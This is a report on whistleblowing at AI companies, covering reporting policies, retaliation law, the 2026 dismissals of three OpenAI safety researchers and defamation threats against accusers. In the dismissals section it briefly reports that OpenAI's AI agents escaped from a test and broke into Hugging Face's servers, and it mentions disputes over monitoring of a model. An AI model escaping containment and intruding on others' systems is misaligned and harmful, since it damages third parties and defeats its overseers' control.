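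The company aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest before assigning the case and promises an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances. In cases such as harassment or retaliation, staff may contact the accuser again 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes to ask whether anyone has retaliated against them.

| | SB 53 | EU directive | OpenAI's policy, for misconduct |
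| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acknowledgment | No deadline | 7 days | Aims for 2 business days |
| Updates | Every month | Within 3 months of acknowledgment | Within 30 days, then at closure |
| Anonymous reports | Company must accept them from covered employees | Each country decides | Accepted |

These deadlines do not apply to what OpenAI calls AI safety concerns, such as weak safeguards or a gap in testing before a launch. The compliance team and experts review these concerns to see whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The team can pass a concern to senior leaders or to the board's Safety and Security Committee, or conclude that the appropriate people have already dealt with it. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation.

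There is a reasonable case for separating safety concerns from misconduct, since two honest engineers can disagree about whether a model is safe enough without either doing anything wrong. But the categories overlap. OpenAI lists noncompliance with its main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, as a safety concern, and intentional violations of its safety policies as misconduct. An engineer who reports that a vice president knowingly skipped a required test should say that she is alleging an intentional violation. Otherwise the company may review the decision instead of investigating the vice president.

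OpenAI's definition of good faith requires only a reasonable belief that misconduct "may have occurred," whereas the federal rule requires a reasonable belief that the allegation is true. The lower standard suits a reporting line, because people who notice a problem early rarely have all the evidence. Reports that the accuser knows to be false or misleading get no protection.

OpenAI promises to be fair to both sides and to interview those involved, but its policy gives the accused no right to see the evidence, comment on a draft or appeal. The investigator takes the findings to "the appropriate manager," and together they decide the outcome and any discipline.

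The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises people inside AI companies, had assessed OpenAI's 2024 policy and sent the company recommendations. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the new version the most comprehensive that any leading AI company has published. AIWI counts 8 of its 13 recommendations as at least partly addressed, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when the assessment arrived.

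AIWI still found gaps in the policy. It does not commit OpenAI to SB 53's monthly updates or quarterly reports to directors, and it includes no separate route for complaints about senior leaders and no appeal for accusers who disagree with the outcome. It is also unclear how independent the compliance team is from executives. AIWI acknowledges that OpenAI may do some of these things without having written them down.

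OpenAI's written promise to protect an accuser's identity is firmer for an engineer in Dublin than for one in San Francisco. In the policy's EU appendix, OpenAI promises not to reveal her identity beyond authorized staff without her explicit consent, unless the law requires it. For accusers outside the EU, it promises only that it will limit who learns her name to a small number of people on a "strict need-to-know basis," and the company decides who needs to know. OpenAI could extend the firmer promise to everyone by moving one paragraph from the appendix into the main text.

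### Anthropic's policy

In December 2025 Anthropic published a policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets out how the company will manage catastrophic risks. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), staff can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside provider. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan, a cofounder. Reports about his own behavior go to the company's president.

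This routing sends reports to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who understands the subject but also oversees compliance with the RSP. A report that the company has broken the RSP may therefore also be a report that he missed something. The president, Daniela Amodei, is the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, so an employee with a complaint about the chief executive might reasonably want it to go to an outside director instead.

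Anthropic's policy is narrower than OpenAI's. It doesn't cover harassment, fraud or other violations of law, which Anthropic handles under policies it had not published. AIWI wanted to know how these policies fit together, which outside research partners could use the channel, and what legal basis Anthropic had for treating internal reports as protected from retaliation. AIWI praised Anthropic for promising to monitor compliance with the policy through internal and external reviews, a promise it said no other leading AI company had made publicly.

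Anthropic has since rewritten its commitments, so what counts as a breach has changed. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and an accuser has to check which version was in force when the reported events happened. Anthropic's Transparency Hub, updated the same month, still lists an anonymous channel for reporting violations of the policy, along with an emergency alert system and a general forum for safety suggestions.

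### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other large American developers have published less. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), part of the nonprofit's comparison of AI companies, found no public whistleblowing policy at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Google's code of conduct describes how to raise concerns and forbids retaliation. Meta's code mentions a "Whistleblower and Complaint Policy" that the public cannot access. In January 2026, AIWI still listed all three companies as not having published their whistleblowing policies.

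The institute also surveyed companies about their own policies. Meta's answers do not appear in the published results, and the Chinese developer Z.ai skipped the questions on whistleblowing. The table shows the answers alongside scores that the institute gave separately, apparently on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Company | Its own answer on anonymous reports | Its own answer on deadlines | Score for two-way anonymity | Score for confidentiality |
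| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Technical protection, plus confidentiality for named accusers | None | 10 | 10 |
| Anthropic | Technical protection, plus confidentiality for named accusers | Apparently blank | 10 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind | Technical protection | Apparently acknowledgment in 7 days, updates in 30, outcome in 90 | 10 | 2 |
| xAI | Allowed, with no technical measures specified | None | 5 | 0 |
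| Meta | No published answer | No published answer | 10 | 8 |

The companies reported these answers themselves. OpenAI's answers describe its 2024 policy, so the lack of deadlines in them is out of date. The question on deadlines shows only three answers, and the layout suggests that the most generous is Google DeepMind's. Yet the Future of Life Institute gave Google 0 for acknowledging reports within seven days and 2 for giving feedback within three months. The institute may have had no document confirming the answer, and employees can't rely on a deadline that appears only in a survey.

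OpenAI's answer about whether its policy protects disclosures to outsiders such as regulators, journalists and civil-society groups is also weaker than it looks. The company chose "full" protection, according to the Future of Life Institute, but added a note that the policy specifically protects disclosures to government agencies. The 2026 version likewise names regulators, law enforcement and legislators as the outside authorities staff are free to report to.

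That limit matters for staff who work with outside evaluators, since METR, a nonprofit, is not on the list. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) reports that Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026, said he was told the company no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations." Koch helps lead AIWI and is a critic of OpenAI. OpenAI says the three researchers mishandled sensitive information, which they dispute. Whichever account is right, a researcher who wants to warn an evaluator about a model can't assume the reporting policy covers the conversation.

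### Whether staff trust the channels

A well-written policy does little if staff don't know about it or suspect it will be used against them. AIWI's campaign page *AI Companies* reports that many of the current and former insiders AIWI interviewed did not know or understand their company's reporting system. One anonymous respondent to AIWI's survey wrote that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly." People who contact a whistleblowing group are probably more distrustful than their colleagues, so these replies can't show how common the feeling is.

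AIWI also warns that internal reporting may be dangerous, citing US Securities and Exchange Commission figures in which 95 percent of documented retaliation cases involved people who had first reported inside their company. But most people report internally first anyway, including three-quarters of those who received awards from the commission in 2021. An employer also can't easily punish someone who went straight to a regulator and whose name it never learned. The 95 percent figure may therefore reflect the protection secrecy gives as much as the danger of internal channels.

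Companies could give staff better evidence by publishing how their channels perform. AIWI suggests figures such as the number of reports, the share that are anonymous, the outcomes, and the percentage of accusers who later left. None of the leading AI companies published such figures when AIWI compared them. Some companies have resisted even requests to publish their policies. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, one AI company, which Koch declined to name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign.

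Small organizations have to publish such figures carefully. If a nonprofit with 12 staff announces that it received one harassment complaint this year and upheld it, everyone there will know whose it was. The nonprofit could instead combine five years of cases or pool its figures with those of other nonprofits that use the same outside investigator.

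## Retaliation

Retaliation is harmful treatment of a person because they reported misconduct or helped an investigation. An accuser who gives her name has to trust her employer not to retaliate, and so does an anonymous accuser once somebody guesses who she is. Employers seldom admit to retaliation. They usually give another reason for firing the accuser, and sometimes that reason is true.

### The three parts of a claim

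Suppose an engineer tells her lab's board that a vice president cut outside testing of a new model from four weeks to four days. Nineteen days later, the lab fires her for emailing an evaluation log to her personal account. She did email it, which violated the security policy. To win a retaliation claim, she has to show that her report was protected activity, that the lab harmed her, and that the report helped cause the harm.

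Protected activity is reporting or cooperation for which the law forbids retaliation, and many sensible warnings don't qualify. Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of law. They can report to a government agency, to someone with authority over them, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The protection applies even if reporting is part of their job. But if the lab's promise of four weeks was voluntary, breaking it may have been legal, and the engineer's report may not count. She has a better case if the promise was in a published safety framework, because California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

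A lab can retaliate against someone who reports misconduct without dismissing her. It could demote her, cut her bonus, move her to a dull project or give her a bad reference. When a worker claims retaliation for reporting discrimination, the US Supreme Court asks whether the treatment might dissuade a reasonable worker from complaining. A manager's quiet warning to other labs not to hire her would meet that test, but a manager's failure to greet her in the morning probably would not.

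The causal link is usually the hardest part to prove. If the manager who fired the engineer had never heard of her report, it can't have influenced him, unless someone who knew about it pushed him to act. A gap of nineteen days is suspiciously short, but her email breached the policy in the same period.

### How strong the link must be

Under the stricter test, the accuser must prove that her report was a but-for cause, meaning that the lab would have kept her if she had not made it. The report doesn't have to be the only cause. If the lab would have given anyone else only a warning for the email, both the email and the report are but-for causes of the firing. American federal law uses this test for employees who say their employer punished them for reporting discrimination or harassment.

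Under other laws, the accuser must first prove by a preponderance of the evidence that the report was a contributing factor, meaning that it played some part in the decision. If the accuser does so, the employer must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing anyway.

The Supreme Court explained this test in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024). Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS and had to certify that his reports reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to slant them. UBS fired him soon afterward and said it was cutting jobs. A jury found for Murray, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because he had not proved that UBS meant to retaliate. The Supreme Court unanimously held that he did not have to prove this. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects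 people who report fraud at public companies, the question is whether the bank would have kept an otherwise identical employee who had made no report. A manager who fires an accuser because her complaint upset an important client has therefore retaliated, even if he sincerely regrets firing her.

But Murray has not clearly won. In 2025 the appeals court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had told the jury that a report contributes to a decision even if it only tends to affect it.

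California uses the same two stages, under section 1102.6 of the Labor Code. The state's Supreme Court confirmed this in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022). In that case, a paint salesman said his manager had told him to spoil slow-selling paint so that a store would have to discount it. PPG said it fired him for poor performance, and the court held that he did not have to prove this reason was false.

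| Test | What the accuser must prove | What the employer must then prove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| But-for cause | The employer would probably have kept her if she had not reported | Nothing |
| Contributing factor | Her report probably played some part | By clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted anyway |
| EU presumption | She made a protected report and suffered harm | That it had duly justified grounds |

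The choice of test decides many of the close cases. Suppose a judge finds that the vice president's anger about the report contributed to the engineer's dismissal, but thinks it 70 percent likely that the lab would have fired her for the email alone. She loses under the but-for test, because there is only a 30 percent chance that the report made the difference. If clear and convincing evidence means about 75 percent, she wins under the contributing-factor test, because 70 percent falls short of that standard. The two tests give different results whenever the judge puts the chance that the lab would have fired her anyway between 50 and 75 percent.

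### SB 53 and the EU directive

SB 53 forbids AI developers to retaliate against covered employees who report certain dangers or violations of the act, and it forbids contracts and policies that prevent such reports. Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe what they report. If an employee sues, the contributing-factor test applies.

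Under the act, the reported danger must come from a catastrophic risk, which *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) summarizes as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. An engineer who reports that a model gives dangerous medical advice to a few people at a time would probably have to rely on the ordinary Labor Code. Most staff outside safety work would too, because they are not covered employees under the act.

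The European Union's directive gives the accuser more protection. Once she shows that she made a protected report and suffered harm, a court must presume retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it acted on duly justified grounds. The directive forbids threatened and attempted retaliation as well as completed retaliation, and its examples include poor performance reviews and industry-wide blacklisting. It also protects colleagues who helped her and relatives who could face retaliation at work because of her report. She can keep this protection after going to the press, for instance if she first reported to the authorities and they took no appropriate action in time. But the breach she reports must concern one of the areas of EU law that the directive lists.

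### Purely internal reports and the federal bill

American law can give employees less protection from retaliation if they report misconduct to their employer before telling a regulator. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), a vice president said his company had fired him for telling senior managers about suspected securities violations. He had not told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The Supreme Court held that he could not use the anti-retaliation provision of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial law, because the act defines a whistleblower as someone who has reported to the SEC. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act does protect internal reports, but he had missed its much shorter deadline for complaints.

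The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would directly protect internal reports about AI. According to *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali et al., 2026), an analysis that supports the bill, it would cover current and former employees and independent contractors who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to a supervisor, a regulator, the attorney general or a member of Congress. The bill would use the contributing-factor test. A successful accuser could get her job back, with twice her lost pay plus interest, and no contract could waive these rights.

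The same analysis finds several gaps in the bill. It protects a report of danger only if the company failed to "appropriately respond," a phrase with no settled meaning in federal whistleblower law. A company could point to almost any response, such as a single meeting, and argue that the accuser has no protection. The bill does not cover reports of state law violations, so an employee who reports only that her company violated SB 53 would have to rely on California's protections. It also excludes staff of outside evaluators who test a developer's models without working for the developer, although they may be the first to notice that the developer has reported their results selectively.

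Senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in May 2025, and the Senate referred it to committee. Congress had not passed it by August 2026. In June 2026, two senators proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Sayidali and colleagues thought gave the protections their best chance of a vote. A House discussion draft from the same month, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), also has a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers.

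### How often accusers suffer retaliation

There is no good estimate of how common retaliation is in AI organizations. The nearest recent evidence is *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026). Beri and Baker randomly sampled 30 cases from public lists of notable whistleblowers and recorded what happened to each person. They spent 90 to 180 minutes researching a typical case. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020, and the most common industries were intelligence and energy.

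Between 57 and 67 percent of these people suffered retaliation: 17 certainly did, and the evidence about three more was unclear. Harassment was the most common form, at 27 to 37 percent, followed by unjust termination, at 20 to 30 percent. At least four people received death threats. Reporting damaged the careers of about half, but 17 to 30 percent ended up better off.

The sample probably makes retaliation look more common than it is, because it consists of well-known cases and retaliation helps make a case well known. Reports that managers welcome and act on quickly get less publicity. But Beri and Baker also note that their sample includes only people whose reports succeeded, so it leaves out anyone whose employer frightened them into silence. Even with a random sample of 30, the margin of error around the lower figure would run from roughly 39 to 73 percent.

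In 1995 the Research Triangle Institute surveyed people who had made research-misconduct allegations in cases on file with the federal Office of Research Integrity. About two-thirds of the 68 who replied reported at least one bad consequence, such as pressure to drop the allegation, a counter-accusation or ostracism by colleagues. Far fewer said they had lost a job, and most said they would report misconduct again.

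This survey also has a selection problem, since it left out people whose universities never passed their allegations to the federal office, some of whom may have withdrawn their allegations under pressure. People with a grievance may have been more likely to reply, while the worst affected may have left science and been hard to find. It also relied on accusers to judge why things had gone wrong for them. Many junior researchers work on short contracts, and some would have lost their positions even if they had accused no one.

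A lab could get better evidence on retaliation by following everyone who reports misconduct for two years afterward and comparing their pay, promotions and departures with those of similar colleagues who made no report. A large AI company has the data to do this, but a nonprofit with 12 staff would have to pool its cases with those of other organizations.

### Is it riskier to report internally?

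AIWI cites research by Kohn and colleagues finding that over 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involve people who reported internally. AIWI adds that reporting internally may increase the risk of retaliation, but the figure alone is not enough to establish this because it also depends on how many people report internally.

Suppose 1,000 employees report misconduct, 900 to their employer first and 100 to a regulator first. If employers retaliate against 30 percent of each group, 270 of the 300 retaliation cases, or 90 percent, will involve internal reports, even though the two routes are equally risky.

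The answer depends on what share of people report internally first. If 75 percent do, the same 90 percent of retaliation cases would mean that internal reporters face three times the risk that external reporters do. If 97 percent do, they face about a quarter of the risk. AIWI gives the 75 percent figure for successful SEC cases in 2021, but everyone in those cases eventually went to the commission, so the figure excludes people who told their manager and stopped there. The share for all accusers is therefore probably higher, though nobody knows by how much. In Beri and Baker's famous cases, only half of first reports were internal.

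An engineer deciding where to report should probably consider carefully which law would protect her and who would receive her report. AIWI recommends consulting an independent lawyer first. That is good advice for anyone with a securities complaint because, after *Digital Realty*, the order in which she tells people could determine whether she can sue under Dodd-Frank.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

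An employer can also keep people quiet by threatening harm. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit documents tied departing employees' vested equity to a promise not to disparage the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign and risked nearly $2 million, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

A legal test that begins with a report does not cover these terms if the threat works, because nobody then reports anything and there is no protected activity to punish. Gitau and colleagues therefore want the federal bill to forbid companies from discouraging reports, as an SEC rule already does for reports to the commission.

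### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in the fall of 2026 shows how hard it can be for outsiders to establish a causal link. The dispute followed an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July, in which its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI asked the nonprofit evaluator METR to investigate independently, and METR published its report in late August. On September 9, a letter to OpenAI from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited reporting that the company might have limited the independent audit.

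The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1 that Korbak, Balesni and Wang had left OpenAI. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, and he and Balesni had both worked on the company's own investigation, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

OpenAI said the three researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures." It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving multiple violations, and did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident. It has also denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) mentioned reports that some material may have gone to an outside AI safety organization.

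Each of the three gave a different account of the reason. Korbak said the head of safety told him verbally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Wang said OpenAI told her it was for accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department never finished removing it. Balesni said he was told it was for speaking too much to outside safety organizations.

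On October 8 the three people OpenAI had dismissed published a four-page letter. They denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, a technology publication, and denied any impropriety in their dealings with METR. They wrote that Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and had taken care "to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them," ABC News reported. The three feared that OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify giving outside auditors less access. They also wrote that firings "executed and communicated so abruptly" were chilling the company's open culture.

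*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 20 House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, at the end of October. They asked him to protect whistleblowers at the company and to keep one of its models paused until independent oversight existed. The letter added political pressure but contained no evidence about why OpenAI had dismissed the three.

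### Testing both accounts

OpenAI should win under every test if its account is completely right. On that account, its investigators found breaches of the information policy, and the researchers' views on safety played no part. Those views would therefore not be a contributing factor, and the company would have a justified ground.

If Korbak's account is right, causation is easy to prove, because the company punished him for doing what it hired him to do. He could still lose on whether this was protected activity. METR is neither a government agency nor his superior, so California's statutes do not obviously protect what he told it. He would have a stronger claim if he had also warned a manager that, for example, OpenAI was understating an incident that may have broken the law. Blumenthal's letter says the break-in could be considered a federal crime. No public account identifies such a warning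 by any of the three.

Wang's case is different because the reason she reports for her dismissal, leftover access to a mailbox, has nothing to do with METR. She would need to show which concerns she had raised, who knew about them, and why that access led to dismissal.

Both sides could also be partly right. Suppose Balesni left one sensitive detail in a document, and OpenAI would normally have given a warning, but his managers were already tired of his contacts with outsiders. If those contacts included a protected report, the report would be a but-for cause of his dismissal even though he had broken a rule. If the managers might well have fired him anyway, the choice of test could decide the case, as it does for the engineer who emailed the log.

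Several records could help separate the accounts.

| Record | Would favor OpenAI's account | Would favor the researchers' account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When the investigation began, and who asked for it | Security staff opened it after a routine alert | An executive asked for it after a dispute over METR's access |
| The terms of METR's access and Korbak's instructions | He sent material that the terms excluded | A manager had approved what he sent |
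| Balesni's documents, beside the originals | Sensitive details remained | He had removed them |
| Wang's request to the IT department and the mailbox log | She made no request, or kept reading messages | She made a dated request and stopped reading |
| Messages among the people who decided | They discussed only the breaches | They complained about the researchers' safety work |
| Penalties for similar breaches | Other staff lost their jobs too | Other staff got warnings |

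The last comparison is probably the most useful, but only if it includes the right people. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reported that OpenAI fired two other researchers in 2024 for allegedly leaking information. These firings are weak evidence that the company punishes leaks consistently, because one of the two, Leopold Aschenbrenner, also says that his warnings were part of the reason. By his account, which Zvi's *OpenAI #8* discusses, he had shared a planning document with outside researchers after removing sensitive material, and had earlier sent the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI said that the concerns he raised internally did not lead to his dismissal. A reviewer who compares only safety researchers cannot learn how OpenAI treats people who mishandle information but have never criticized its safety work. The reviewer would need to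 look at sales staff, product engineers and executives who broke the same rules.

Outsiders can't currently see any of these records. If one of the researchers sued, a court could order OpenAI to produce many of them, although the company might claim that its lawyers' part in the investigation is privileged. AIWI notes that OpenAI does not promise in its reporting policy to waive privilege in such disputes.

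The chilling effect that the letter describes can occur even if OpenAI acted properly. A researcher still at the company knows that three colleagues who worked on safety lost their jobs, and that at least two of them say it was over contact with outsiders. Because she doesn't know which act the company objected to, she may answer fewer of an evaluator's questions. Written reasons that named the rule and the act would show her what is still allowed.

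### Safeguards before and after a dismissal

A lab can require an outside review before it dismisses anyone who has recently reported misconduct. The reviewer would ask the question from *Murray*, whether the lab would fire an otherwise identical employee who had made no report, without repeating the whole investigation. She would need the authority to delay the dismissal until she had an answer. In the meantime, the lab could cut off the employee's access to sensitive systems. Twenty hours of review at $300 an hour would cost $6,000.

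A time limit for presuming retaliation is harder to set in AI safety than elsewhere, because raising concerns is part of a safety researcher's job. Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to include a rebuttable presumption of retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report. California already has a similar presumption for some complaints. But a safety researcher who sends her managers a warning every two months would always be within 90 days of her last one, so the timing of her dismissal would be almost no evidence of retaliation. For such staff, the lab should review every dismissal, and the reviewer should give more weight to comparisons with other employees than to timing.

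To make those comparisons, the lab needs a register of past breaches and penalties, without names. Suppose it shows that 12 people emailed internal files to personal accounts over two years. Ten got warnings, and the two who lost their jobs were the only ones who had reported misconduct. If the lab had picked two of the 12 at random, the chance of picking those two would be 1 in 66. That is strong evidence of a pattern, unless those two had sent something much more sensitive than the others. A small nonprofit with no past cases could instead write down a range of penalties for each kind of breach before it knows who will commit one.

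Reviewing only dismissals will miss quieter retaliation, which may be more common. In Beri and Baker's sample, harassment was more frequent than unjust termination. OpenAI's policy provides for check-ins 30 to 45 days after some cases close. These can catch open hostility but probably come too early to catch a poor annual review or a missed promotion. A lab should check again after six months and after a year. It should look at the accuser's rating, bonus and projects as well as ask how she is, because she may not know that her manager passed her over for an opportunity.

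Equity needs separate protection because it can be worth more than salary. An engineer might earn $400,000 a year and have $1.5 million in unvested shares. If a court finds retaliation a year after her dismissal, double back pay under the federal bill would give her $800,000. She could still lose the shares if she doesn't return to the job, because the bill doesn't mention equity and, according to Gitau and colleagues, case law on unvested equity is unsettled. Her contract could let the shares keep vesting during the review and require the lab to set aside the rest until any retaliation claim ends.

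### Accusers who have broken the rules

Managers worry that these safeguards would let people escape discipline by reporting something first. An engineer who learns on Monday that the security team has found her emails could file a complaint about her vice president on Tuesday.

Dates can settle much of this. If the lab opened the security case before she complained, her complaint can't have caused it, though it could still have influenced the penalty. A complaint she knows is false gets no protection. The legal tests all allow an employer to fire an accuser if it can show that it would have treated someone who hadn't complained the same way, which is easy if it usually fires people for the same breach and has kept the records.

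The contributing-factor test requires a lab to keep or pay an accuser even when it is 70 percent likely that the lab would have fired her anyway. In ten such cases, about seven accusers will be protected from a penalty they would have received without reporting anything. That may be acceptable if the test persuades many other people to speak up, but managers are right that it is a drawback.

Protecting critics from dismissal may also harm their colleagues. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, a few weeks after she opposed a product launch and warned about the safety of children. OpenAI said her dismissal was unrelated to her objections and that it had fired her for "sexual discrimination against a male employee," which she denies. Making her harder to dismiss would have been unfair to that employee if the allegation was true, but a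 false allegation could have been a convenient way to remove a critic.

When an employee who recently reported a concern is herself accused of misconduct, the lab should have one person investigate the allegation and another decide whether the proposed penalty matches past cases. Meanwhile, the lab can move her away from the colleague who complained about her without cutting her pay or stopping her shares from vesting. If the allegation proves true and the penalty is the usual one, the lab should impose it, however recently she made her own report.

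## Defamation threats

A person accused of misconduct may threaten to sue the accuser for defamation, meaning a false statement that harms someone's reputation. Defamation law is meant to protect people who are falsely accused, but a guilty person can just as easily threaten to sue, and an accuser who can't afford a lawyer may withdraw a true allegation. Investigators who write reports and companies that announce dismissals also risk being threatened with defamation suits.

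### Elements and defenses

An accused person who sues for defamation in California must show a publication that is false, defamatory and unprivileged, and that naturally tends to injure or causes a specific loss, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 933 (Aguiar-Curry)* (2023), an analysis of a bill on harassment complaints. "Publication" means telling somebody else, so an email to one director is enough. Defamation is called libel when written and slander when spoken.

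Suppose an engineer writes that her team lead ran a safety test twelve times and hid the eleven higher scores. If he did, truth is a complete defense, even if she got a detail such as the month wrong. Attributing the claim to someone else is not a defense. If he didn't hide the scores, she can be liable even for accurately reporting that "two colleagues told me he hid the scores."

Someone threatened with a defamation claim can also defend an opinion if they accurately state the facts behind it. "He ran twelve tests and reported one, which looks dishonest to me" gives readers the facts they need to judge for themselves. "In my opinion he's a fraud" is harder to defend because readers will assume the writer knows something they haven't been told.

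Inside an organization, the most useful defense against a defamation claim is qualified privilege, which covers honest statements to people with a legitimate interest in hearing them. For example, an engineer who honestly complains to a director about a team lead's safety tests could be wrong and still not be liable, because the director has a legitimate interest in the complaint.

Malice defeats this privilege. California courts find malice if hatred or ill will motivated the speaker, or if she lacked reasonable grounds for believing what she said and so recklessly disregarded the other person's rights. The second test resembles the good-faith test in the federal research-misconduct rule, but the first is harder on accusers. If an engineer hates her team lead, his lawyers could use her angry messages to argue that hatred motivated her complaint. An accuser should therefore keep insults out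 of her complaint and her texts about it.

### Who has to prove what

In the United States, an accused person who sues for defamation usually has to prove that the statement was false, at least when it concerns a public issue. In England, under the Defamation Act 2013, the person who made the statement has to prove that it was substantially true.

Suppose a manager sues an engineer who says he took her off a project because she declined his dinner invitation. There were no witnesses, and the judge finds the two equally believable. In California the manager loses because he has to prove her account false, but in London the engineer has to prove it true, so she loses unless she has another defense. Few trials are this evenly balanced, but the difference in burden probably affects many cases that never reach trial, because an accuser in England has to pay to gather the proof.

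In American law, liability also depends on how careful the speaker was. A public figure must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Lawyers call this "actual malice," although it does not require ill will. A private person suing over a matter of public concern generally has to prove at least negligence. The chief executive of a leading AI company would probably count as a public figure, while a junior analyst probably would not.

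Under English law, defamation claimants don't have to prove carelessness, so an honest mistake is not a defense in itself, but they must show serious harm to their reputation. A speaker has a defense if the statement was on a matter of public interest and the speaker reasonably believed that publishing it was in the public interest.

### Suits aimed at speech

Some people file lawsuits they don't expect to win, to wear critics down with the cost of defending themselves. Lawyers call these strategic lawsuits against public participation, or SLAPPs.

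Suppose an engineer is sued for defamation over her accusation and has a 95 percent chance of winning. Her defense will cost $100,000, and losing would cost another $500,000 in damages. If she can't recover her legal fees, her expected cost is $125,000, and she pays $100,000 even if she wins. If she recovers all her fees when she wins, her expected cost falls to $30,000.

When the accused sues a complainant for defamation, California's anti-SLAPP law lets her ask the court to throw out the suit early. She first has to show that the suit arises from speech or petitioning connected with a public issue. If she does, the accused has to show a probability of winning, and at this stage the court accepts his evidence as true. He normally pays her legal fees if her motion succeeds, but she pays his if it was frivolous.

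The result of a defamation suit can depend on where the accuser first complained. The Senate committee describes the case of Pamela Lopez, a lobbyist who accused Matt Dababneh, then a member of the California Assembly, of sexual misconduct in a hotel bathroom. He denied it, resigned and sued her for defamation. An investigator hired by the Assembly substantiated her complaint. The trial court threw out the part of his suit about her statements to the legislature but not the part about her statements to the press. She appealed and won on the rest because the press statements concerned a legislative proceeding. Most people who report harassment complain to an employer and can't use that argument.

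California has since widened the protection. Section 47.1 of the Civil Code, in force since January 2024, protects people who tell anyone, without malice, about sexual assault, harassment or discrimination they experienced. They must have had a reasonable basis for filing a complaint, whether or not they filed one. A defendant who wins can recover legal fees and three times the damages for any harm the lawsuit caused, according to Justia's *CA Civ Code § 47.1* (2024).

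The first judgment under the section appears to have come in September 2025. Cowan and Fordiani (2026), in *New California law protects sexual assault/ harrassment survivors from retaliatory lawsuits*, describe the case of their client Ramonia Young, a hospital worker who had reported a coworker for sexually harassing comments. Her employer investigated and disciplined him. When she later sued, he filed claims against her, including one for defamation. The court ruled for her on all his claims and found that he had no admissible evidence to support them.

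Section 47.1 was only one of three privileges that protected her. Another was the absolute privilege for official proceedings, which covered her internal complaint because her employer was a public body. A complaint to a private AI company would not have that protection. Even with these privileges, the judgment came 28 months after she sued.

England offers accusers much less protection. Parliament legislated in 2023 for early dismissal of SLAPPs, but only those about economic crime. The law doesn't cover accusations of harassment, and it would cover an accusation of faking test results only if it concerned something like a fraud on investors. Judges can dismiss any hopeless claim early, and the loser normally pays most of the winner's costs, but an accuser whose defence depends on disputed memories may have to go to trial.

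### From the board to a public post

An accuser can lose protection by saying the same thing to a different audience. Suppose the engineer with the dinner invitation complains to her lab's board in March. The lab finds that her manager harassed her, and he leaves. In June a recruiter from another lab phones for a reference. In September she describes what happened on a public forum.

Her complaint to the board has qualified privilege in California and England. California law expressly covers an employee's sexual harassment complaint to an employer if she bases it on "credible evidence." Winston & Strawn's *California Grants Additional Protections to Communications Linked to Sexual Harassment Complaints* says that phrase remains undefined.

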